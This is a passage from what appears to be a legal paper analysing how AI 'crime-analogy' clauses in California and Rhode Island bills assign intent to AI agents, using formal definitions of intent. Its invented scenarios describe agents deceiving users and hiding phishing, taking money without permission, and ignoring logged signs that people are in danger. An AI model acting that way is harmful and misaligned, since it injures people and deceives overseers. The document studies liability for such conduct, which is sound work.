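O'Keefe et al. anticipate the objection that giving duties to AI agents is too anthropomorphic. A more serious obstacle is that the wording of these clauses refers to a human and doesn't mention the model's own state of mind. The reading also depends on records that the developer controls, so a developer that kept fewer logs might have fewer crimes to report. One answer to the objection about anthropomorphism is that the law already attributes knowledge to corporations, which have no minds either. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court approved adding together what different employees knew and treating the total as the bank's knowledge. But a bank has employees with minds, and Mukherjee and Chang concede that corporate criminal liability presupposes a guilty human somewhere. A better answer is to use the model's records without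 adopting the reading. A warning in an agent's log is evidence of what an imaginary human in its position would have known, and so are the results of any test for a model's intent.

### The objective reading

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) agree with the sceptics that current AI agents "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They conclude that the law should stop depending on intentions, because otherwise people might escape liability by using AI programs. Suppose a loan company's debt collectors threaten families with violence, and the company then replaces them with an AI agent that sends the same threats. It would be absurd if the threats became lawful because nobody intended them. Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards, which many areas of law already have.

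Applying an objective standard to a crime-analogy clause means asking what a reasonable person in the agent's place would have foreseen. This is easy to confuse with the imagined-human reading, but the imagined human may be dishonest, which a reasonable person never is. Suppose an agent hides customers' deposits in a secret account. Under the imagined-human reading, the question is what a person who did that was trying to do, whereas under the objective reading it is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that the customers would lose their money. A reasonable person would have, but that doesn't establish an intent to steal.

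The objective reading therefore suits gross negligence much better than intent. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) makes a similar distinction, using the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's division of crimes into those that require knowledge, those that require only negligence and those that require no fault. It suggests that, for some programs, a prosecutor may be unable to charge crimes that require knowledge but could still charge crimes with a "reasonable person" standard. That would leave manslaughter and a few other crimes under SB 1047, but almost nothing under the closed list.

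The reading covers more conduct if one treats the model as intending whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Courts cannot do this to human defendants. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held it unconstitutional to tell a jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. That rule protects people on trial for crimes, and nobody is on trial under these clauses, so a legislature could probably adopt such a presumption for AI systems. Reading one into SB 53 is harder, because it would turn murder into a crime of carelessness, and the legislature listed murder but left out involuntary manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin argue about how the law should treat the use of AI. A future bill could follow their advice, but their approach is not a natural interpretation of "murder" and "theft".

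### One event under the four readings

Suppose a contractor is digging a rail tunnel in California, and an AI agent runs the ventilation with instructions to reduce the electricity bill. Early one Sunday morning, with nobody supervising it, the agent stops the fans in a section that the shift roster lists as empty. A crew of sixty is working there, and carbon monoxide from their diesel machines kills them all. Four minutes earlier, the agent had written in its log that the gate had counted sixty people in and none out, so the roster might be out of date.

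The last column shows what would happen under SB 53 if the agent had never read the gate counter and had written no such entry.

| Reading | What someone has to decide | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | SB 53, without the log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Did the agent cause the deaths, and is there a crime of the right kind? | Counts | Counts, if "murder" can mean any killing | Still counts |
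| Imagined-human | What would an engineer have known if he had written that entry and then stopped the fans? | Counts, at least as manslaughter | Probably counts, as implied-malice murder | Probably does not count |
| Functional | Did the crew and the danger to them figure in the processing that led the agent to stop the fans? | Counts, at least as gross negligence | Counts only if they did | Counts only if other evidence shows that they did |
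| Objective | Would a reasonable engineer have foreseen the deaths? | Counts | Does not count, unless one presumes intent from foreseeable results | Same answer |

All four readings lead to the same result under SB 1047, because gross negligence does not require awareness. Stopping the fans when the log contains that entry is a gross departure from reasonable care, whoever or whatever does it. The choice of reading matters most for crimes that require more than carelessness, which are nearly all the crimes left on the closed list. The statutes that removed the mental-state words therefore made it more important to decide whose mental state counts.

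For those statutes, the imagined-human reading is the best of the four. It fits their wording and keeps the difference between murder and manslaughter, which the category reading removes and the objective reading makes less clear. It also makes the log useful as evidence, because a person who wrote that sixty people might be in the tunnel would have known that stopping the fans could kill them. A defender of the functional reading might object that a language model can write a sentence that doesn't influence what it does next. That is a reason to look for further evidence, but the developer would then have to explain why the agent stopped the fans four minutes after noting that people might be inside.

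### Three drafts of SB 1047

California's legislature rewrote the clause several times in 2024. The first version is in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. The table also includes wording that an Assembly committee proposed in June, between the second draft and the final one.

| Version | What the model's conduct had to be |
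|---|---|
| February 7, 2024 | Conduct that "would violate the Penal Code if undertaken by a human" |
| June 5, 2024 | The same, if the human acted "with the necessary mental state", and the conduct caused bodily harm, theft or harm to property |
| June 18, 2024 (committee proposal) | A "serious or violent felony", if done by a human "with the requisite mental state" |
| August 2024 (as passed) | "a crime specified in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", if committed by a human |

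The February draft contains no mental-state words, so it does not support the category reading, which depends on them. An analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee's April hearing on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) paraphrased the clause as conduct that "would be criminal if done by a human". The draft and the paraphrase both fit the imagined-human reading well, and both would also have covered any Penal Code crimes that require no fault.

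Of the three main drafts, only the June 5 draft connects a mental state to someone who acts, and that actor is a human. A small slip in the California Legislature's text also implies a human actor. The text refers to bodily harm "to another human", and "another" makes sense only if the one doing the harm is human too, so the drafters had apparently already substituted a person for the model.

The meaning of the June wording is less clear. On one interpretation, the test is whether a human who did what the model did, and who had the necessary mental state, would have committed a crime. The mental state is then assumed, so nobody has to prove it. The result is extreme, since almost any fatal accident would have been murder if the person responsible had wanted the victim dead. On the other interpretation, the conduct counts only if the facts support the necessary mental state. That is more sensible,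 although the first interpretation arguably fits the grammar better.

The final text dropped these words. The ordinary assumption that legislatures delete words for a reason supports the view that this changed the meaning. Whether the change narrowed or widened the clause depends on what the June words meant. If they meant that the mental state was assumed, deleting them narrowed the clause, because someone now had to work out what the human would have been thinking. If they set a condition, deleting them may have widened it. The remaining mental-state words now described the crime instead of the person, as the category reading requires.

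The case for no change in meaning is simpler. Conduct does not "constitute a crime" that requires intent unless there is intent, so the June words only spelled out what the clause already implied. On this view, the August words were meant instead to exclude offences that require no fault. The drafters may have needed them to replace "serious or violent felony", which would also have excluded minor offences and is also absent from the final text.

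The California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of June 18 gives no reason for the mental-state words. It explains the committee's amendments one by one, including changes to the definitions of "developer" and "full shutdown", and describes the rest as "various language changes" to clarify the bill. The analysis also reports that Wiener had agreed to keep adjusting the bill's language "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". This favours the view that the later rewording changed nothing important, although the promise was a general one. The committee also worried that, because of a badly drafted exemption, the bill might not cover "an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree". It treated this as a mistake to correct and did not discuss whether a robot can intend to stab anyone, which is mild evidence against the sceptic.

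LegiScan's *CA SB1047* lists another amendment on July 3, the day after a 9–1 committee vote, so the final wording probably entered the bill then or in August.

On balance, the case for no change is stronger, because it gives the words "constitute a crime" their normal meaning in every draft. But this history should carry little weight today, because SB 1047 never became law and a court interpreting SB 53 would start with that law's own text. The history is most relevant to bills that copy the open wording, and even there it shows only what California legislators were thinking.

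### Before release and after an incident

Before release, a developer has no act to classify. Suppose the developer of the tunnel agent tests it two hundred times in a simulated tunnel, and in six runs it stops the fans while people are inside. The people appear in the logs of only some of those six runs, so the developer cannot know whether they will appear in the log of the first real accident.

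At this stage it makes sense to act almost as if the category reading were correct. If a model might perform the outward part of a murder, the developer usually cannot rule out that it will do so in circumstances where a human would have known of the danger, so the risk belongs in the framework. If the risk turns out to be an innocent malfunction, the developer has only done some extra testing and written a few extra paragraphs, whereas people could die if the framework omits a real risk.

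After an incident, there are logs, instructions and a sequence of actions to examine, and it would be strange to classify the event without them. The tunnel developer can read the log entry about the gate and ask what an engineer who wrote it would have known. If there is no such entry and the agent had good reason to believe the section was empty, the developer may conclude that the deaths fall outside the four named crimes, even though its own framework listed the danger before release.

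"Catastrophic risk" can mean the same thing in the framework and the incident report even though the evidence differs. A single definition governs both, and courts presume that a definition means the same thing every time it is used. In both cases, the question is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed the crime. The developer has to estimate how likely that is across many possible events before release, and then answer the question for one actual event afterwards.

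This approach creates a risk for the developer. If its framework describes the shutdown of the fans as "conduct equivalent to murder" and a shutdown kills sixty people, an attorney general will quote the phrase against the developer. The developer can reduce this risk by stating that the framework assesses dangerous conduct regardless of the mental state behind it.

SB 1047 handled the period after an incident differently. The California Legislature's final text prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so developers would have had to consider the comparison to a crime before release. Its definition of a safety incident was much less demanding and required only that an event "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, for example because a model had acted on its own without a user's request. Under that definition, the tunnel developer could have had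 to report an agent that stopped the fans in an empty section, without anyone needing to decide whether the incident itself resembled a crime.

### A bill without the mental-state question

A drafter can avoid the problem by not requiring fault. In July 2026, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for states that makes frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". The bill requires the claimant to show that the model caused harm of the required size, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, and does not compare the model's conduct with a crime. It also prevents developers from arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or that it had "intelligence, understanding, or intent" of its own.

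The four readings would not matter under this bill. Lawyers for the families in the tunnel case would not need the log entry to prove a mental state. But the sixty deaths would meet the threshold only if the developer's models had caused at least forty more within twelve months. The bill goes much further than the reporting laws in California and New York.

A reporting law could drop the fault requirement and cover any sufficiently large harm that a model causes without oversight. Such a law would be easier to apply, but it would include harm that no one would call criminal. Suppose an agent floods an empty industrial estate to save a city from a burst dam. A human who did the same would probably have a defence of necessity, so a clause limited to conduct that would be a crime if a human did it would exclude the event. A no-fault clause would include it unless the drafters wrote an exception.

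## Building the imagined human

In the tunnel case, the log entry made it easy to tell what an engineer in the agent's position would have known. Most incidents require more assumptions. Before anyone can ask what a human would have intended, they have to decide what that human knows, what he can do, what instructions he has and what he believes about his surroundings. A nurse who injects a patient with poison commits murder if she knows what is in the syringe, but probably no crime if the pharmacy labelled it as saline.

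The enacted clauses give no guidance on this. Rhode Island's H 5224, a bill that never became law, gives some.

### Rhode Island's presumption

H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers of very large models liable in civil lawsuits for certain conduct by their models, however careful the developers had been. This applied to conduct that would amount to negligence, an intentional tort (a civil wrong such as fraud or battery) or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The bill covered only victims who were not users of the model, and it did not apply if the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. Unlike the crime-analogy clauses in California and New York, it set no minimum number of victims.

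Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, helped design the Senate's version of the bill. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. Under existing law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the harm, and they might not be able to.

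The bill would have let them rely on the agent's conduct instead. But some torts require a particular state of mind, and many people doubt that AI systems have any. Weil gives this as the reason for the bill's presumption, which works in four steps:

1. The finder of fact (the jury, or a judge sitting alone) puts a "natural person" in circumstances similar to the agent's. He has been told to start a profitable business, he has an email account, and nobody checks his work.
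2. This person takes similar actions. He writes to strangers in the name of their bank, collects their passwords and deletes the sent messages.
3. The finder of fact asks whether he would, more likely than not, have had the mental state that the tort requires. A person who did all this almost certainly meant to deceive, so the law presumes that the agent did too.
4. The developer can offer evidence that the agent had no such intent. The finder of fact must still find intent unless the evidence persuades them that there was none.

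The last step puts a heavy burden on the developer. In federal civil cases, a presumption ordinarily requires the other side only to produce some evidence, and the burden of persuasion does not shift.

The bill also bars a developer from arguing in its defense that AI systems cannot have mental states, which rules out the objection raised by Mukherjee and Chang. The developer can still try to prove that this particular agent lacked the intent in question, for example because it took the recipients for invented characters in a training exercise. Evidence for that defense has to be about the agent, not the natural person. The bill therefore starts with the imagined-human reading and allows the functional reading to correct it.

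The presumption applies only to "torts", although the bill's liability rule also covers crimes. This matters to anyone borrowing the presumption for a crime-analogy clause, because many crimes have a counterpart in tort that may require a less culpable state of mind. A traveller who mistakes someone else's suitcase for his own and gives it away can be liable for conversion, which is roughly the civil version of theft, but his honest mistake means he is not guilty of theft.

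FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025) reports that the House committee recommended on February 11, 2025 that the bill be "held for further study", and lists no later action. Representatives tried again a year later with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It kept the presumption, with separate rules for jury trials and for judges sitting alone, but dropped the size threshold for models and allowed users to sue as well. Two defences still referred to a "covered model", a term the new text no longer defined.

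Castro (2026), in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*, reports that a House bill for "individuals injured by artificial intelligence" failed in the 2026 session. The article gives no bill number, but the description matches H 8052. The presumption is therefore not legally binding, though it is useful as a way of reasoning.

### What the imagined human can do and what he knows

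"Similar actions" is harder to apply than it looks, because agents work at speeds that people cannot match. The agent that repeated the same insulin order forty thousand times because of a loop error is better compared to a pharmacist who started a faulty script and left it running than to one who typed out every order. The pharmacist who typed them would have had weeks to think about it, and a jury would suspect him of something sinister. The one who ran the script would have made a single decision, which is closer to what the agent did. A useful rule is to give the imagined human whatever tools he would need to work at the agent's speed, and then to count how many decisions he made rather than how many orders he entered.

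The imagined human's expertise matters just as much. Suppose an agent that runs a public swimming pool tells a robot to pour acid into the chlorine tank, and the gas kills sixty swimmers. An ordinary adult might not know that the mixture is poisonous, but a pool technician would. H 5224 could be read to mean either person. Its "adult human of sound mind" could be anyone, although a separate defence refers to "humans who perform the same function". The words "sound mind" at least prevent the developer from arguing that only an insane person would have done what the agent did.

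The technician is usually the better choice, since nobody would put someone who knew nothing about pool chemicals in charge of a pool. But if the crime requires actual knowledge, the imagined technician should not know more than the model does. If tests show that the model regularly gets this chemistry wrong, a technician who knew the correct answer would be guilty of murder because of knowledge the model did not have. What he *should* have known matters only for crimes of negligence.

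Some AI agents have no obvious human counterpart. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a general-purpose assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. The paper uses the example against proposals to judge a model's negligence by comparing its error rate with that of humans, because there is no natural group of humans to compare it with. The example also shows the difficulty of choosing an imagined human, since the assistant's counterpart might be a butler, an electrician or a tenant. One way to narrow the choice is to look at what the assistant was doing when the fire started. If it was overriding the safety cut-out on a heater, it should be compared with someone competent to work on heaters.

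Whether the imagined human's knowledge comes from the model's training data or its working context has a larger effect. A model's working context is the material in front of it when it acts, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and its own notes. Its training data may include much of the public internet. The imagined human cannot know everything in the training data, because, as explained earlier, that would make nearly every accident reckless. But if he knew only what was in the context, he would lack common knowledge, such as the fact that people need to breathe.

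It helps to separate general knowledge from facts about the particular event. The imagined pool technician needs general knowledge to do the job, and one can check whether the model has this knowledge by giving it similar tasks. If it correctly keeps acid away from chlorine in 97 of 100 trials, it is fair to say the technician knows the danger. Particular facts, such as whether anyone was in the pool that morning, should normally come from the context. If the training data included a local newspaper article from two years ago reporting that the pool's ventilation was broken, that would be weak evidence that the agent knew about the ventilation when it acted.

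Even the agent's context can contain more than the imagined human should be assumed to know. A technician who had once leafed through a manual might well have missed a warning about acid on page 612, even if an agent that had loaded the same manual could be said to have "read" it. The developer can rerun the agent with and without that page. If the page makes no difference to what the agent does, there is little reason to assume that the technician had the warning in mind.

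### One copy or many

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and they do not all see the same information. Suppose a railway uses two copies. One reads an inspection report and notes that a bridge could collapse under a loaded train. The other, which draws up the timetable, never sees the report and sends a full passenger train across, and seventy people die. If the copies count as one person, that person knew about the bridge and sent the train anyway, which could be murder in California. If they count as two people, the one who sent the train did not know about the danger, and neither appears to have committed murder.

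*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the underlying difficulty that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so a "single" agent is often an ensemble. Company law has precedents for and against combining what different people in an organization know. The court in *Bank of New England* added together what different employees knew, as described earlier. But in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, another federal appeal court rejected that method of proving a company knew its claims were false.

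Ramakrishnan is sceptical about pooling. In one of his examples, a user tells one chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal, and that chatbot stores the conversation. A week later, she asks a different chatbot from the same company about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. One could treat all the models behind one website as a single agent, but he calls this "conceptually strained". Doing so would also expose a company with one website to more liability than a company with two, even if both had ignored the same danger.

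The crime-analogy clauses refer to "a human", in the singular, which also counts against pooling what the copies know. The more natural reading gives the imagined human only the information that reached the copy that acted. If the first railway copy had put its warning in a shared file and the second had opened the file before drawing up the timetable, the second would have known. If the second could have opened the file but did not, the question is whether it was careless.

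This rule needs one exception, for an agent that divides a job so that no helper understands it. Suppose a coordinating agent plans an explosion at a factory. It asks one copy to disable the pressure alarm "for maintenance" and another to raise the pressure "for a test". Under the Model Penal Code, a person who causes an innocent person to carry out a crime is responsible for it as if he had done it himself. The imagined human should therefore be the coordinator.

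Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent splits up a user's request and delegates the parts to specialized agents from other developers. The paper argues that current liability proposals still assume a single agent. A specialized agent in these systems is like a human contractor who has seen only his own work order.

If the law doesn't pool what the copies know, a developer could keep each copy ignorant and so have fewer crimes to report. A legislature could prevent this by treating the copies' knowledge as pooled for reporting purposes, but none has done so. In the railway case, the victims' families would do better to argue that the railway or the developer was negligent in letting the warning go unread.

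### Mistaking a real target for a simulated one

A mistake of fact is a false belief about the situation. Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, it is a defence if it negates the state of mind that the crime requires, so whether the mistake has to be reasonable depends on the crime.

| What the crime requires | Effect of an honest but careless mistake |
|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | Cancels the mental element |
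| Recklessness | Cancels it, unless the person was aware of a substantial risk that he was wrong |
| Gross negligence | Does not cancel it if the mistake was itself a gross departure from reasonable care |

California adds a complication, because its courts generally require the mistake to be reasonable if the crime is one of general intent.

Suppose a bank wants to test its fraud alarms. The developer of an agent builds a copy of the bank's payment system, fills it with invented customers and tells the agent to move out as much money as it can without triggering an alarm. A technician enters the wrong network address, and the agent connects to the real system. Overnight it moves $1.2 billion out of real accounts, describing the balances in its log as "synthetic".

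The right comparison is with a security tester who has the same instructions and the same wrong address. He believes the money does not exist, so he does not intend to deprive anyone of it and has not committed theft, even if a more careful tester would have noticed the error. The analysis would be different if the agent had turned off the oxygen in a real hospital that it took for a simulated one. A human with the same honest belief would not be guilty of murder, but might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter if the mistake was grossly careless. Involuntary manslaughter would have counted under SB 1047 but does not count under SB 53.

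The result depends on which facts the "circumstances" include. A man who empties the accounts in a bank's live payment system looks like a thief, unless the circumstances include his employer having told him the system was a copy. H 5224 does not settle whether to include what the agent had been told, but leaving it out would make the comparison unfair and exclude every mistake of fact from consideration.

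The agent's belief may also change during the night. Suppose at two in the morning it sees customers replying to the bank's automatic text messages. If it writes "probably part of the test" and carries on, the imagined tester has some doubt but still believes he is in a simulation. If it writes "these seem to be real people, but only the total counts", the imagined tester can no longer plead mistake. The Model Penal Code treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not.

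A model can also invent its false belief. Suppose nobody mentioned a test, and the agent decided by itself that the bank was imaginary. A person of sound mind would hardly have believed this, so the presumption of intent under H 5224 would probably arise, and the developer would have to prove that the agent held the belief. Putting that burden on the developer is sensible for a crime such as theft, because an absurd belief can be a defence if it was honest, but judges and juries are right to be suspicious of it. They can check whether the agent's other actions fit the belief. For example, an agent that thought the bank was imaginary would have had no reason to write a false explanation to its real auditors.

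Crediting a model's beliefs can have perverse results when its developer caused them. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, one might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a database its developer supplied, a court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd that the developer could escape liability because the model was right to trust it. But this can happen under a crime-analogy clause, because the clause is about the model's conduct. The technician's wrong address in the bank case would matter in a negligence lawsuit against the developer, but it would not make the agent's conduct theft.

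### The objection that models are not like people

People can infer intent from conduct because they know a lot about other people. If a man spends three nights digging a tunnel into a bank vault, we can infer that he wants what is inside, because digging is exhausting and he could go to prison. A model does not get tired or fear prison. It might try ten thousand ways into a building because each attempt takes almost no effort, and one of them might happen to look like burglary.

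TechNet (2026), an association of technology companies, made a broader version of this objection when it opposed H 8052. It wrote that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose and only produce outputs from statistical patterns, so the presumption was "an unworkable legal fiction". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rejects a similar description of agents as machines that merely respond to their programming, because agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. That is a good answer to the claim that agents have nothing resembling a purpose. But an agent may deceive someone for reasons that no human would have, so the inference from a human's state of mind could still be wrong in a particular case.

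H 5224 addresses this problem by letting the developer rebut the presumption. If the agent tried ten thousand ways to get into a system, the developer can produce records of the 9,999 attempts other than the one at issue. It also has the model and can rerun the event. The lack of a human motive does not settle the matter either, because a prosecutor does not ordinarily have to prove motive, such as why a thief wanted the money.

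Being able to rebut the presumption of intent helps a developer less when nobody can explain what the model did. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, writes in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that the presumption makes it much easier for plaintiffs to win, given how opaque AI models are. If the developer has to persuade the jury and cannot explain the act, the act counts as intentional. That may be tolerable in a lawsuit over stolen identities, where either the victims or the company that built the agent must bear the loss, but it is harder to defend under SB 53, where an unexplained accident could be treated as murder.

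For the enacted clauses, it is therefore better to use only the first three steps of the presumption. These steps describe an ordinary inference from conduct, which a judge could draw without a special statute. Shifting the burden of persuasion would require one. Leaving out that shift gives up a benefit, because a developer that has to rebut a presumption has a reason to keep detailed logs. Ramakrishnan is less optimistic about such incentives and warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing harm.

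### Behaviour closely analogous to serious wrongdoing

Ramakrishnan thinks an AI system can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious, if it can pursue ends in service of its goals. If a model hires a hitman, he finds it fairly straightforward to call this an intentional tort. He finds it much harder to call a model negligent when it produces a wrong diagnosis without intelligible deliberation.

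His own proposal concerns the developer's negligence. It starts from a gap in the law, which is that people generally have no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. If a stock trader's parrot escapes and repeats market tips, a passer-by who loses money by following them cannot sue the trader. Under the ordinary rules, a stranger defrauded by a model likewise cannot sue its developer. But a general duty to avoid enabling fraud would go too far, because it could make a programming teacher liable for a former student's fraud.

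Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty, under which developers would have to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. He gives several reasons, including the commitments developers have made to governments. Another is that the developer made the agent and its disposition to do wrong, whereas an employer who hires a dishonest clerk did not make him dishonest.

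He adds a rule about evidence that would let courts treat a model's behaviour as a malfunction if the model behaves much as a human agent would, and in a way that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. Many states already have a similar rule for products that clearly malfunction. The jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care.

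The comparison with a human matters less here than in H 5224. It only gets the victim's case to a jury, which then judges the developer, so nobody has to reach a final view on what the model intended. A crime-analogy clause does require a final view, because its test is whether the conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it.

But the closeness of the analogy still helps us decide how much to rely on the imagined human. The phishing agent chose victims, lied to them and hid the evidence, and a person's reasons for doing those things are a good guide to what the agent was doing. The agent that tried ten thousand ways into a building is a less certain case. It behaved much like a burglar if it got in and went straight to the safe, but if it recorded that the door was open and moved on to the next one, the resemblance and the evidence that it intended to steal are both slight.

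## Establishing intent from a model's behaviour

An agent that breaks into a building and goes straight to the safe is almost certainly trying to steal. Most acts are harder to interpret because they have several effects, and whoever applies the clause has to decide which of them the agent was trying to bring about. A developer can sometimes test this directly by restoring the agent to the moment before the act, changing one fact and seeing whether it still does the same thing.

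Several researchers have turned this idea into formal definitions of intent. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an artificial entity cannot have criminal intent. These definitions don't disprove his claim, but on the imagined-human reading, the results of tests based on them are still useful evidence.

### Fixing the outcome

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this example to separate what Bob intended from what he merely caused. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

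In general, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action at least as good for the agent. For an action *a*, an alternative *b* and an outcome *o*, the condition is:

value of *a* ≤ value of *b*, with *o* fixed as it would have been under *a*

"Value" here means expected utility, which is how much the agent wants each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that result is. The definition builds on one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which also compares actions while holding some of their effects fixed.

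Intent depends on what the agent believes, because the probabilities are the agent's own estimates. In an old philosophical example that both papers discuss, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend it when he hit the pedestrian.

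Testing one outcome at a time can fail when someone has several sufficient reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb at a restaurant table because he wants both diners dead, and who would have done it for either death alone. If the first diner were certain to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the second, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would wrongly imply that he intended neither. The solution is to treat both deaths as certain at once, and then remove from the set any outcome that makes no difference, such as the broken crockery.

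### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to finish rendering an animated film by Monday but has run out of money for computing time. It finds a login for a sister company's account, transfers $40,000 out without permission, buys the computing time and finishes the film. The transfer runs through an old accounting server. The agent estimates in its log that the transfer has a 97% chance of crashing the server, and the server does crash.

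To apply the definition, suppose that the agent gains 100 points from the finished film, loses 10 by making the transfer and loses 5 if there is a crash. The transfer is then worth 100 − 10 − (0.97 × 5) = 85.15 points. Leaving the account alone produces neither a film nor a crash, so it is worth 0. The table shows how the value of leaving the account alone changes when each outcome is guaranteed in turn. The fourth column contains invented results of the kind a developer might get by rerunning the agent 200 times under each condition.

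| What is guaranteed in advance | Value of leaving the account alone | At least as good as the transfer (85.15)? | Transfers in 200 reruns | What the outcome was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No | 184 | |
| Someone else will finish the film | 100 | Yes | 2 | Goal |
| The agent has $40,000 of its own to spend | 100 | Yes | 5 | Means |
| The server is 97% likely to crash anyway | −4.85 | No | 181 | Side effect |

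The agent directly intended to finish the film and get the money. It did not directly intend the crash, although it was nearly sure the crash would happen.

The means an agent chooses count as intended even if its final goal is admirable. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. An AI agent that empties a bank account to prove that the bank's security is weak is in much the same position, unless it believes that the bank agreed to the test.

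### When a foreseen side effect counts as intended

Ashton also adapts oblique intent to algorithms. Under his definition, an agent obliquely intends a result if it directly intends something else and estimates that the result will almost certainly follow from its action or from that action's success.

The server crash qualifies if 97% counts as "almost certain". Ashton gives no number, and neither does the Model Penal Code, which uses "practically certain". A developer's lawyer could say that an agent that estimated a 3% chance of avoiding the crash was taking a risk, though a very large one. That argument is weaker if the agent does the same thing repeatedly. With two independent transfers, the chance of at least one crash is 99.91%.

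The source of the remaining 3% can also matter. In Ashton's example, a man puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. Suppose the bomb has only a 10% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if his plan works, so under Ashton's definition he obliquely intends their deaths. Likewise, if the bank rejects 3% of transfers and every successful one crashes the server, the agent knows it cannot get the money without the crash.

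This conditional rule comes from English proposals for law reform. Under the Model Penal Code, a person must instead be practically certain that his conduct *will* cause the result, so a bomber whose bomb has a 10% chance of exploding may not "know" that anyone will die. An American prosecutor could still seek a murder conviction by proving extreme recklessness.

None of this matters for the theft in the film example, because the agent directly intended to take the money. It would matter if the old server had run a hospital's ventilators and the 97% had been the chance of a patient dying. In Illinois, 97% would surely satisfy the murder statute's test of strong probability. New York defines intent as a "conscious objective", so foreseeing the death there would not amount to intending to kill, and the question would become whether the agent showed depraved indifference.

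### Describing the outcome and the alternative

The result of the test can depend on how finely one describes what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem in which someone saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits and kills one man, whose body stops it. If the model of the situation treats the hit and the death as separate outcomes, the person intended only the hit, because the death wasn't needed to stop the trolley. If it treats them as a single outcome, the person intended the death.

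A defendant accused of theft could make the same argument. An agent that takes $40,000 acts to get the money, and the owner's loss may make no difference to its choice. It would still make the transfer if the owner were going to lose $40,000 in some other way, so the loss looks like a side effect. Yet theft in California ordinarily requires an intent to deprive the owner. The sensible answer is to describe outcomes as the offence does and to treat taking someone's money as depriving them of it. New York avoids most of the difficulty because an intent to appropriate the property is enough there.

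One also has to choose which alternative action to compare with the one taken. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, if the film agent could have robbed either of two companies, comparing one robbery with the other would imply that it did not intend to get the money. For a crime-analogy clause, the natural comparison is with a lawful option, such as leaving both accounts alone or asking for a bigger budget.

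Ashton's definition of direct intent is considerably wider than the fix-the-outcome test. It has four conditions: the agent had a choice, it could observe or infer the result, it foresaw that its action could cause the result, and it aimed at the result. The last condition is the problem, because an agent can meet it implicitly if another available action was less likely to cause the result. The film agent could have made a crash less likely by leaving the account alone, so under this rule it directly intended the crash. The rule also implies that a driver who takes a slightly more dangerous road to save five minutes intends to crash. Ashton defends the rule as reflecting how courts infer aims from choices, but it removes the distinction between intent and risk-taking. Anyone using his definition for murder or theft should require an explicit aim.

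Ashton is more helpful than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on cases where an agent is unlikely to succeed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win but does not intend to. Ashton points out that in criminal law, an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. By the same reasoning, an agent that tries ten thousand passwords, each with a tiny chance of working, intends to get into the account if it tries them in order to get in.

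### Rerunning the agent

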